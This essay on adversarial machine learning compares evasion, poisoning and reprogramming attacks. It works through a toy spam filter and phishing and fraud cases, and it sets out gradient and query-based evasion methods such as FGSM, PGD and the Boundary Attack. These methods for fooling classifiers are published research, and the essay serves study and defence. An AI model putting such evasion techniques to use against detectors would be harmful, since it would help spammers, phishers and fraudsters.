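# Evasion attacks compared with poisoning and reprogramming: changing a model's output without changing its weights

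## Weights, inputs and the points at which a model can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Such a system, called a model, gets most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for example, may learn from old mail which messages to block. Learning from examples gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes altered images that made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes.

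An evasion attack gives a trained model an input crafted to produce a wrong output. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data, so that training produces a different model. A reprogramming attack leaves the model unchanged but gets it to do a different task, such as counting squares when its developers built it to recognise photographs. All three make the model's outputs serve someone other than its owner, but they differ in which part of the computation the attacker targets and for what purpose.

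### Training and inference

We can write a model as a function f(x; w). The input x is whatever the model receives each time it is used, such as the pixels of a photograph or the word counts of an email. The weights w, also called parameters, are the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A large neural network has billions of weights and the spam filter below has four, but they play the same role in both.

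Training sets w. The developer collects a training set, in the usual case pairs (xi, yi) of an input and the right answer for it, and picks a loss function ℓ that measures how far an output lies from the right answer. The loss is zero when the two agree. A common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Training then looks for the weights that make the total loss over the training set as small as possible:

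w* = the w that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xi; w), yi)

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) states the problem in nearly this form. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's survey of the field's first decade, uses the same idea but includes the weights explicitly.

The formula covers only the training examples. Developers trust the result on new inputs because they assume these will come from the same distribution as the training set, an assumption called stationarity. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, treat the failure of this assumption as the core of the security problem. An attacker who controls part of the training data, or part of what the model receives after training, can violate the assumption.

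Inference is the period after training, when people use the finished model. The weights stay fixed at w*, and the model computes f(x; w*) for each input x.

That is so for ordinary inference, but some systems go on learning from the inputs they process. Barreno and colleagues call them online learners, and warn that an adversary can use this ability to adapt to shift the model's behaviour gradually, which may be hard to detect. A filter that retrains every week on recent mail is a mild case, because an email it classifies on Monday can be a training example on Friday.

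### A spam filter with two features

Suppose a spam filter uses only two features of a message: x1, the number of words about prizes ("winner", "claim", "prize"), and x2, the number of words about meetings ("agenda", "schedule", "meeting"). Each message is then a point (x1, x2).

The developer trains the filter on twenty messages. The ten spam messages average four prize words and no meeting words, written (4, 0), and the ten legitimate ones average (0, 4).

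Training finds, for each group, the point m with the smallest total squared distance to the group's messages. Setting the derivative of Σ(xi − m)² to zero gives Σ(xi − m) = 0, which only the mean satisfies. Barreno and colleagues use the same fact in analysing an anomaly detector that draws a sphere around the mean of its training data. The filter's weights are the four coordinates of its two means, (4, 0) for spam and (0, 4) for legitimate messages.

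At inference the filter measures how far a new message lies from each mean, and subtracts:

score = squared distance to the legitimate mean − squared distance to the spam mean

= [x1² + (x2 − 4)²] − [(x1 − 4)² + x2²]

= 8x1 − 8x2

If the score is positive, the message is nearer to the spam mean and the filter blocks it. A message with three prize words and one meeting word, (3, 1), has a squared distance of 9 + 9 = 18 to the legitimate mean and 1 + 1 = 2 to the spam mean. Its score is 18 − 2 = 16, so the filter blocks it. The short formula gives the same score, 24 − 8 = 16.

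The squares cancel in the last step, so the rule is simply to classify a message as spam if it has more prize words than meeting words. The coefficients 8 and −8 are twice the difference between the two means in each coordinate, 2 × (4 − 0) and 2 × (0 − 4). In general the score also has a constant term, which is zero here only because the two means are equally far from the origin. Different training messages would have given different means, and so a different rule.

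A spammer who wants (3, 1) delivered can therefore either rewrite the message, which changes x, or tamper with the twenty training messages, which changes w.

Real spam filters use far more than two features. SpamBayes, a statistical filter, uses the individual words of a message and classifies it as spam, legitimate or "unsure". It can also be attacked through its training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

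### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything, which Biggio and Roli divide into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with its loss, and the trained weights. In a black-box attack the attacker can only query the model, or has no contact with it at all. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its weights.

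What an attacker needs to know depends on the attack. To rewrite a message so that it passes the filter above, a spammer needs only the coefficients 8 and −8. Gradient attacks, described in a later section, do this for large networks by using the weights to calculate which changes to an input move the output fastest. To shift the spam mean by a planned amount, the spammer would want to know that there are ten spam messages with an average of (4, 0).

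Without any of this, a spammer with a mailbox behind the filter can still send test messages, note which ones arrive, and fairly soon suspect that messages pass once the meeting words outnumber the prize words. The number of tests needed depends on what the spammer already knows. According to Barreno and colleagues, an attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary the model uses may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen ones. They assume that attackers know the algorithm, as is usual in security.

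A spammer who has no mailbox behind the filter, and so cannot test messages on it, could collect similar mail, train a private copy of the filter and craft messages against that copy. The spammer would be relying on transfer, meaning that an input crafted against one model also succeeds against another.

The term "black box" can suggest that attackers know less than they do. Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge" for this reason. Anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it filters spam, and so has a fair idea of what its training data looked like and which changes might matter. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that monitors what programs do when they run. Adding code that never runs will not affect this detector, and an attacker who does not know that will fail to evade it.

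The white-box assumption overstates what most real attackers know, since few have the training data and weights of the system they attack. Researchers still use it to test the worst case, because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should survive one with less. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, and call black-box attacks the most practical.

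### How the division by time arose

Research on attacks during training began separately from research on attacks against trained models. Barreno and colleagues trace the theory of training attacks to Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who asked how much malicious error in the training data a learner could tolerate. In general, a learner can keep its error rate below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples, which is about 9% for an error rate of 10%.

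Early work on inference-time attacks focused on spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Biggio and Roli count these emails as the first adversarial examples (the altered inputs in evasion attacks) against such filters. They dispute the common belief that the subject began in 2014, when researchers working on deep networks drew wide attention to the same weakness in image recognition.

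The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues classifies attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which don't affect training. The second is whether the attacker wants hostile inputs let through or the system made unusable, and the third is whether the attack targets particular inputs or any that will work.

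Evasion did not at first fit neatly into the exploratory class, because the 2006 definition stressed gaining information by probing the learner or analysing it offline. By 2010, Barreno and colleagues had redefined exploratory attacks as those that "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". One of their examples is a spammer who obfuscates a message to get it past a filter they cannot influence, which is evasion, although it is not called that.

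The terminology changed gradually. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, on a type of classifier popular before deep networks, still sorts attacks into causative and exploratory before discussing poisoning. By 2018, according to Biggio and Roli, "poisoning" and "evasion" were the more common terms for these two categories.

NIST issued a first draft taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), and later replaced it with the series that includes the 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues. That report divides attacks into training-time and deployment-time. Poisoning happens during training, and the term now covers an attacker's control over the labels, the model's parameters or the learning algorithm's code, as well as over the data. Evasion happens during deployment, after the model has been trained, as do attacks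 that extract private information. A draft successor, which NIST (2026) released on November 9 and left open for comment until December 18, turns to AI agents but still classifies attacks partly by life-cycle stage.

It seems better here to sort attacks by whether they change the model's weights than by when they happen. Timing gives the right answer for most attacks, but only because the weights usually change during training and at no other time. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) divides the life cycle into five stages (pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference) and includes attacks that alter the weights of a finished model directly, for example by flipping bits. The survey's notation marks tampered inputs and tampered weights separately, regardless of when the tampering happens.

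### The two questions

Poisoning changes a model's weights, while evasion changes only the input. A spammer who slips messages into the filter's training set moves the means, and the filter then applies a different rule to everybody's mail. In an evasion attack, the spammer rewrites one message, and the filter still scores every other message as 8x1 − 8x2.

Evasion and reprogramming both change only the model's input, whereas poisoning changes its weights. Evasion and reprogramming differ in the attacker's goal, which is a wrong answer in evasion and a new function in reprogramming.

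Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) raised this second question in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the attack. They observe that earlier attackers wanted either any mistake or one specific output chosen in advance. The spammer is the second kind, and wants the verdict "legitimate". A reprogramming attacker does not have the answers and wants the model to work them out. Someone who makes an image classifier count squares, for example, wants correct counts, just as an honest user would.

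| Attack | Weights | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | unchanged | a wrong answer to a chosen input |
| Poisoning | changed | usually wrong answers, either widely or on chosen inputs |
| Reprogramming | unchanged | right answers to a different task |

The table omits the combination of changed weights and a new function. Developers routinely do this through transfer learning, in which they retrain an existing model for another purpose. Elsayed and colleagues distinguish their attack from transfer learning because an attacker typically cannot alter the model and can change only the input.

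The older schemes have no obvious place for an attacker who wants right answers. Reprogramming would count as exploratory on the influence axis of Barreno and colleagues, since it does not affect training. But their axis for harm covers only hostile inputs that get through and harmless inputs that are blocked, both of which are failures at the model's own task. The 2025 index of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues has entries for evasion and several kinds of poisoning but none for reprogramming. The closest heading is probably "misuse violations", which appears only in the half of the index that covers generative models, which produce text or images.

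## What counts as an evasion attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input x to x′ so that a trained model's output f(x′; w*) is wrong. The altered input x′ is called an adversarial example, and the difference x′ − x is called the perturbation.

An evasion attack has four parts: a finished model, an input the attacker controls, a change to that input, and an output that is wrong by some standard. "Finished" means only that the weights stay fixed during the attack, and the owner may still retrain the model later.

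An evasion attacker may have only slight control over the input. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven kinds of access an attacker might have. Some attackers can query the model and read its score for every class, while others see only its final decision. An attacker with "sensor data access" cannot send the model anything directly, but can change what a sensor picks up, for example by putting an object in front of a camera. Any of these can be enough for evasion.

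Published definitions disagree mostly about whether the input must be a slightly altered version of an existing one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as examples from a dataset with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow helped write, counts any input deliberately built to make a model err, with no size limit on changes and no need for an original input. In the same year, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017) still described inputs "modified very slightly".

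NIST's 2025 definition, by Vassilev and colleagues, falls between these. The attacker wants samples whose classification they can change to any class they choose, "often with only minimal perturbation". The definition assumes an original sample but doesn't require the change to be small.

The original input is not always obvious. For example, a phisher who builds a fake login page may never have made an unaltered version. The page is probably best compared with the one the phisher would have built without a detector to evade.

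### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any output other than the right answer y, so f(x′; w*) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong output t that the attacker chose, so f(x′; w*) = t.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack by Sharif and colleagues that can be untargeted or targeted. The attacker prints and wears a pair of eyeglass frames, either to avoid recognition or to pass as a particular person. Avoiding recognition is untargeted if any other result is acceptable. Passing as a particular person is targeted and usually harder. In a system with 1,000 classes, 999 outputs satisfy an untargeted attacker, while only one satisfies a targeted attacker.

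With only two classes the distinction disappears, since a filter can be wrong about a spam message in only one way.

The word has another meaning in "targeted poisoning", where it refers to particular inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

### Whether the change must be invisible

Much of the research on images is about finding changes that people cannot see. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the usual formal version, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, which means that the distance between the original input x and the changed input x′ is at most ε, a limit the researcher sets.

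Without a limit on the size of the change, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the answer "dog" would not be a mistake. If the change is too small to see, researchers can assume that the right answer is still "cat" without asking anyone to check.

A visible change can also leave the correct answer the same. Vassilev and colleagues report that Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs, which caused a classifier to misclassify the signs. A driver would notice the stickers and still know what the signs meant.

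Spam is an older example. The two-feature filter blocked the message with three prize words and one meeting word, (3, 1), with a score of 16. If the spammer adds "agenda", "schedule" and "meeting" at the bottom, the message becomes (3, 4), its score falls to 24 − 32 = −8, and the filter delivers it. The recipient can read the added words, and the advertisement is unchanged.

Lowd and Meek, who studied spam after Dalvi and colleagues, named this padding trick the "good word" attack in 2005. (Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to Kearns and Li in 1988, but that work belongs to the history of poisoning.) The trick later worked against Cylance, an antivirus product. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers reverse-engineered its list of trusted files and inserted strings associated with that list into malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless.

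In security applications, the altered input must still work, which is often a tighter constraint than invisibility. A malicious program must still run, and network traffic must still follow its protocol. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods designed for images tend to produce impossible inputs when applied directly to such data.

A phishing page has to get past a detector and then deceive a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested the second step with 470 participants, each of whom judged 15 screenshots. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among the genuine ones, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they probably did better than they would have at home.

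They recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages. Adding typos to the text raised this to 85%. Adding images at the foot of the page, making the password visible or changing the background made no significant difference, with recognition between 50% and 56%. A new background alters far more of the screen than a typo does, yet only 3 of the 89 analysed comments on those pages mentioned it. The size of a change is therefore a poor predictor of whether people notice it, and phishers care about more than whether people notice.

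### Who decides that the output is wrong

A successful evasion attack gives the attacker the output they wanted, so the output must be wrong by someone else's standard. Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as an integrity violation, in which a system "misperform[s] against its intended objectives". This makes the owner's purpose the standard. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch, worn on a hat, that defeats face recognition. Using the patch counts as evasion even if it protects the wearer's privacy, because the owner installed the system to recognise faces and it has failed to recognise one.

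The owner's standard also excludes some things that security workers call evasion. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer and were reported by employees of five companies over ten months. Some phishers use cloaking, showing a harmless page to an automated scanner and the phishing form to the victim. A model that classifies the harmless page as harmless is correct, so the attacker has beaten the security system without giving the model an adversarial example.

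An error with no attacker behind it does not count either. Vassilev and colleagues put ordinary inaccuracy outside their subject, and the 2017 definition requires intent. If snow covers part of a stop sign and a classifier misreads it, that is a fault in the classifier. If someone paints the same white patch on the sign to cause that error, it is an attack, even though the model receives the same pixels. Google's image classifier once labelled two Black people as "gorillas", and Raff and colleagues, who use the term more loosely, describe this as an attack by people trying to confuse the algorithm or find its flaws. Unless somebody made or chose the photographs to cause the mislabelling, it was a very bad error, not an attack.

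Energy-latency attacks are harder to classify. The attacker sends an input that makes the model use a great deal of time or power. The weights stay fixed and the attacker controls the input, but the output may be correct when it arrives. Vassilev and colleagues list these attacks under availability rather than evasion, with other attempts to stop people using a system. That seems right, but the attacker wants a late answer or none, so these attacks don't fit a scheme that sorts attacks only by whether the attacker wants a wrong answer or a new function.

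### Evasion in use

Most published evasion attacks are demonstrations by researchers. Some of the best evidence about real attackers comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), whose three industry case studies include one of a commercial phishing detector. The detector combined several models that examined images of web pages, and it referred uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation, in which an attacker uses the model's gradients or scores to calculate the most effective change.

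The sample left out every page that the detector was sure about, so the 2% is not an estimate of how common evasion is. The omission also affects the conclusion about methods, because a well-optimised page would get a confident verdict of "harmless" and never reach the analysts. The study was therefore more likely to find clumsy attacks than good ones.

Yuan and colleagues included 28 of these 100 pages in their experiment. Participants recognised them as phishing 63% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary phishing pages. The phishers had apparently made their pages a little less convincing to people, but this may still help the phishers if the detector would otherwise block the pages.

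For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, ran six detectors on them, and examined 1,000 misses from each. Phishers had removed logos, recoloured or blurred them, and added text. For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible differences like these accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses.

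In the remaining misses, the logos looked much like the genuine ones. Ji and colleagues found that many of these scored just below the detector's similarity threshold, and suggest that some phishers may be making subtle changes deliberately. The evidence for this is thin, because any page missed for lack of similarity has to score below the threshold, and "just below" covers a wide range, such as 0.6 to 0.83 for the detector Phishpedia.

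Intent is also hard to determine for the visible changes. In 194 of Phishpedia's 1,000 misses, the page had an outdated logo. The phisher might have chosen an old logo to confuse detectors, or might just have copied an old page and got lucky. Only the first would be evasion, but the page looks the same in both cases.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, repeats the observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system.

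Attacks on face verification have led to larger frauds. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which verified identities for US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, people wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up images and videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. The figure does not show how many succeeded. Federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used several wigs and got fake driver's licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

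Vassilev and colleagues present all of this as real-world evasion. A mask that makes a face matcher accept the wrong person clearly qualifies, since the attacker has changed what the camera sees and the model has made an error. The other methods are less clear. If someone holds up a photograph of the true account holder, a face matcher is correct to report a match. The error is accepting the photograph as a live person, so the attack is evasion only if a model was supposed to check that a live person was present.

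The same goes for the wigs. If the fake licence showed the man in the wig he wore to the camera, the two faces did match. The wig would count as evasion only against a model that looked for one person enrolling under several names. Calling such frauds attacks on "the AI" doesn't identify which model, if any, was wrong.

### Whether deployed systems need robust models

If real attackers mostly crop and blur, how much should their targets spend on defence? Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not build robust models, which an adversary cannot easily subvert. They estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and robust models are usually less accurate on normal inputs.

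Their argument rests on a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. Both assumptions favour robustness. The error rates are then:

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

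robust model: 1 − A + z

The difference is pA − z, so if all errors are equally bad, the robust model is better only when z is less than pA. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, pA is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model would then have to be more than 94.05% accurate to be better, not counting the cost of the extra training.

Raff and colleagues also examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning. Several were laboratory work, and others were demonstrations that researchers reported to the affected company. Criminals stole money in only one. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get through face verification at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Even in that case, Raff and colleagues think fingerprints or in-person registration would have been a better remedy than a robust model. For other systems,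 they suggest making users register, checking a random sample of predictions by hand, and retraining often enough that crafted inputs stop working.

Researchers have made a similar case about network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense* points out that outsiders normally cannot see a detector's gradients or query it, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that many earlier studies ignored how modern models change over time.

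The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that all errors cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A bank can often recover a loan it made by mistake, but not if a fraudster has already laundered the money. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes kp(A − z) = (1 − p)z. With the same accuracy and attack rate and k set to 10, the robust model can lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even, again ignoring training costs. With k at 100, it can lose almost 48. The answer depends almost entirely on k and p, and I doubt many companies know either.

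The share of attacks that target the model may also grow. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies close off easier routes, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort. They make exceptions to their advice for governments, banks, companies whose models go into other companies' products, and products like Cylance that an attacker can get a copy of and study. Spam, phishing and malware detectors are arguably exceptions too, because everyone who sends them a malicious input wants it to get through.

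An attacker doesn't need gradients to be a threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that real attackers could make random changes, keep whichever works best, and repeat. *A No-Defense Defense* calls blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries, the most practical attacks.

The two sides of this argument can mean different things by "robust". The resource-intensive training that Raff and colleagues have in mind mainly protects against small perturbations, but phishers have found that the cruder method of deleting the logo works better. Ji and colleagues tested this by pairing copies of real brands' pages with misspelled web addresses. Phishpedia caught 68% of the pages when the logo was intact, 59% when they added subtle, computed perturbations to it, and 11% when they deleted it.

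Given those figures, a company could reasonably decide not to pay for resistance to small perturbations, but it would still need to address missing logos. Ji and colleagues recommend reading the text on a page as well as comparing its images, and keeping the list of known logos up to date.

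## How a changed input alters the output of an unchanged model

Adding three meeting words to the spammer's message (3, 1) lowered its score from 16 to −8, while the rule, 8x1 − 8x2, stayed the same. Each meeting word lowers the score by 8, so anyone who knows the rule can calculate in advance that two added words will bring the score to zero and a third will get the message delivered.

The coefficients (8, −8) are the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which means they give the rate at which the score changes as each input number changes. This filter's gradient is the same for every message, but a neural network's differs from input to input, so an attacker has to calculate it for each image or use a method that doesn't need it.

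### One function, two gradients

The score also depends on the filter's weights. With S for the spam mean and L for the legitimate mean, the score of a message x is

|x − L|² − |x − S|²

Differentiating with respect to x gives 2(S − L), which is (8, −8). For the message (3, 1), differentiating with respect to S gives 2(x − S), or (−2, 2), and differentiating with respect to L gives −2(x − L), or (−6, 6). Someone who could edit the weights would use the last two gradients, rather than the first, to decide which way to move the means.

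Developers train neural networks with the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The training program works out how the loss on some examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η ∇w ℓ(f(x; w), y)

Here ∇w means "the gradient with respect to w", and η is a small step size. An evasion attacker holds the weights at their trained values w* and differentiates the same loss with respect to the input:

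x ← x + η ∇x ℓ(f(x; w*), y)

The minus sign has become a plus because the attacker wants to increase the loss on the right answer y. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong answer t and subtracts to reduce the loss on t.

Training and gradient-based evasion attacks both use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Training needs only the derivatives for the weights, so an attacker has to continue the calculation to the input pixels, which usually takes a line or two of extra code.

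### Why small changes are enough

Take any linear score, s = w1x1 + … + wnxn + b. If the attacker changes each feature xi by δi, the score changes by Σ wiδi. Suppose that no feature may move by more than e. The attacker gets the most from each feature by moving it the full distance e, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The largest possible change in the score is therefore

e × (|w1| + … + |wn|) = e × m × n

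where m is the mean absolute weight. With e = 0.01, m = 0.1 and 10,000 features, the score can move by 10, although the average feature contributes only 0.001.

Random noise of the same size changes the output much less. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the contributions would cancel. With every weight at 0.1 or −0.1, the typical change would be 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundredth of what the calculated change achieves. A model whose answers stay steady under random noise can therefore still fail on crafted inputs.

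Goodfellow and colleagues published this derivation and tested it on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel's brightness by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

The formula compares the shift in the score with e, but the output changes only if the shift is large enough to overturn the original score. A model that adds up 10,000 features may also give ordinary inputs larger scores than a model that adds up ten, and a shift of 10 will not overturn a score of 500. A faint perturbation can still outweigh a much stronger image because it matches the sign of every weight, while an ordinary image matches the weights only loosely.

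### The two gradient methods

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method treats a network as if it were linear around the input:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x ℓ(f(x; w*), y))

The attacker runs the model on x, backpropagates the loss to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each derivative, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Here ε limits the change, as e does above. The result is the most damaging change possible within that limit for a linear model, and an approximation of it for a network. Computing it takes only one gradient.

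The approximation worked well on the networks of 2014. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with an error rate of around 1% misclassified 89.4% of the altered images at ε = 0.25, assigning its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's classification of photographs with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

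Since a network's gradient changes along the way, an attacker can do better by taking many small steps and recalculating after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇x ℓ(f(x(t); w*), y)) ]

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
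4. Bring any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection, Π.
5. Repeat from step 2, either a fixed number of times or until the model's answer is wrong.

Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. Four upward steps take it to 108, and it stays there unless its derivative changes sign.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) conjectured in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They had run PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended in different places but with very similar losses. Taking more steps makes the attack stronger, at least against a network trained to resist attack. One such network, classifying the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset,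 was 56.1% accurate under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

An attacker can also add up the loss over many images and look for a single perturbation or printed patch that works on all of them. A later section compares this attack with reprogramming.

### Two experiments from 2013

Gradient attacks on inputs predate both formulas. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) began with a linear classifier trained on 100 handwritten digits. They altered an image of a 3 by following the gradient of the classifier's score until the classifier labeled it a 7. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7.

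The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files and 500 harmless ones. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Removing content from a PDF can break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. A linear detector set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files missed nearly every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attack mostly kept adding the keyword whose weight did most to make the file look harmless, usually one called "Linearized", until that keyword's count reached a cap, then moved to the next.

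Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because the attack used on them was weak. The last layer of these networks squeezed its output g into the range from 0 to 1, which puts a factor of g(1 − g) into every derivative with respect to the input. If a network gives a malicious file a score of 0.9999, that factor is about 0.0001, so the gradient nearly vanishes and the attack makes little progress. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the networks became far easier to evade. Later researchers testing defences mistook a weak attack for a strong defence many times.

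The attack's success rate was only slightly lower without access to the detector's weights. In this version, the attacker collected 100 similar files, used the detector to label them, trained a copy on the labels and calculated gradients on the copy.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on deep networks and looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give a chosen answer t. In practice they minimised

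c|r| + ℓ(f(x + r; w*), t)

with a general-purpose optimiser, keeping every pixel within its legal range and searching for a suitable value of c. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a whole series of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". Over 64 examples the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

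An average distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of ordinary two-layer networks on handwritten digits to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible, but accuracy was still 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues also measured how often these images fool a second network. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Images crafted against one network raised the other's error rate to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the other network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks had no training images in common, so the perturbations must exploit something more general than the quirks of one training set.

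### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights cannot backpropagate through it, but other attacks are still possible. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they use. Score-based attacks use the model's score for every class, decision-based attacks use only its final answer, and transfer attacks use a different model whose weights the attacker can see.

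An attacker who can see the model's scores could estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and watching the output. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so estimating a single gradient this way would take about that many queries. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use the gradient. The method first covers the image with faint vertical stripes, each at the limit of the permitted change. It then picks a random square, shifts each colour channel in it to one limit or the other, and queries the model. The attacker keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, and otherwise undoes it. The method repeats this with new squares, which shrink as the search goes on.

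Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and allowed each pixel value to change by 5% of its range. The attack needed an average of 197 queries on one network, 73 on another and 31 on a third. It failed on at most 0.3% of images. On the third network the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images.

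A decision-based attacker has less information, because the model's final answer stays the same until the input crosses the boundary between two classes. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting across the boundary, with random noise that the model already gets wrong. It takes small random steps, each followed by a small move towards the original image, and discards any step that makes the answer right again. The image gradually looks more like the original, but the model still misclassifies it.

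The final perturbations were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but the attack used about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, a common image network. DeepFool, a gradient attack, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the same network. The 1.2 million figure is for running the attack until the perturbation stops shrinking, and an attacker who only wants the change to be hard to see can stop much sooner.

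*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) made better use of each answer. Its search first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a misclassified image and the original. It then tries about a hundred small random steps u from that point, scores each +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right, and averages:

direction ≈ (1/B) Σ (±1) · u

where B is the number of steps tried. Steps that lead further into the wrong class count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly along the gradient. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries per image were enough to bring about 70% of the altered images within 8/255 of the originals at every pixel. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

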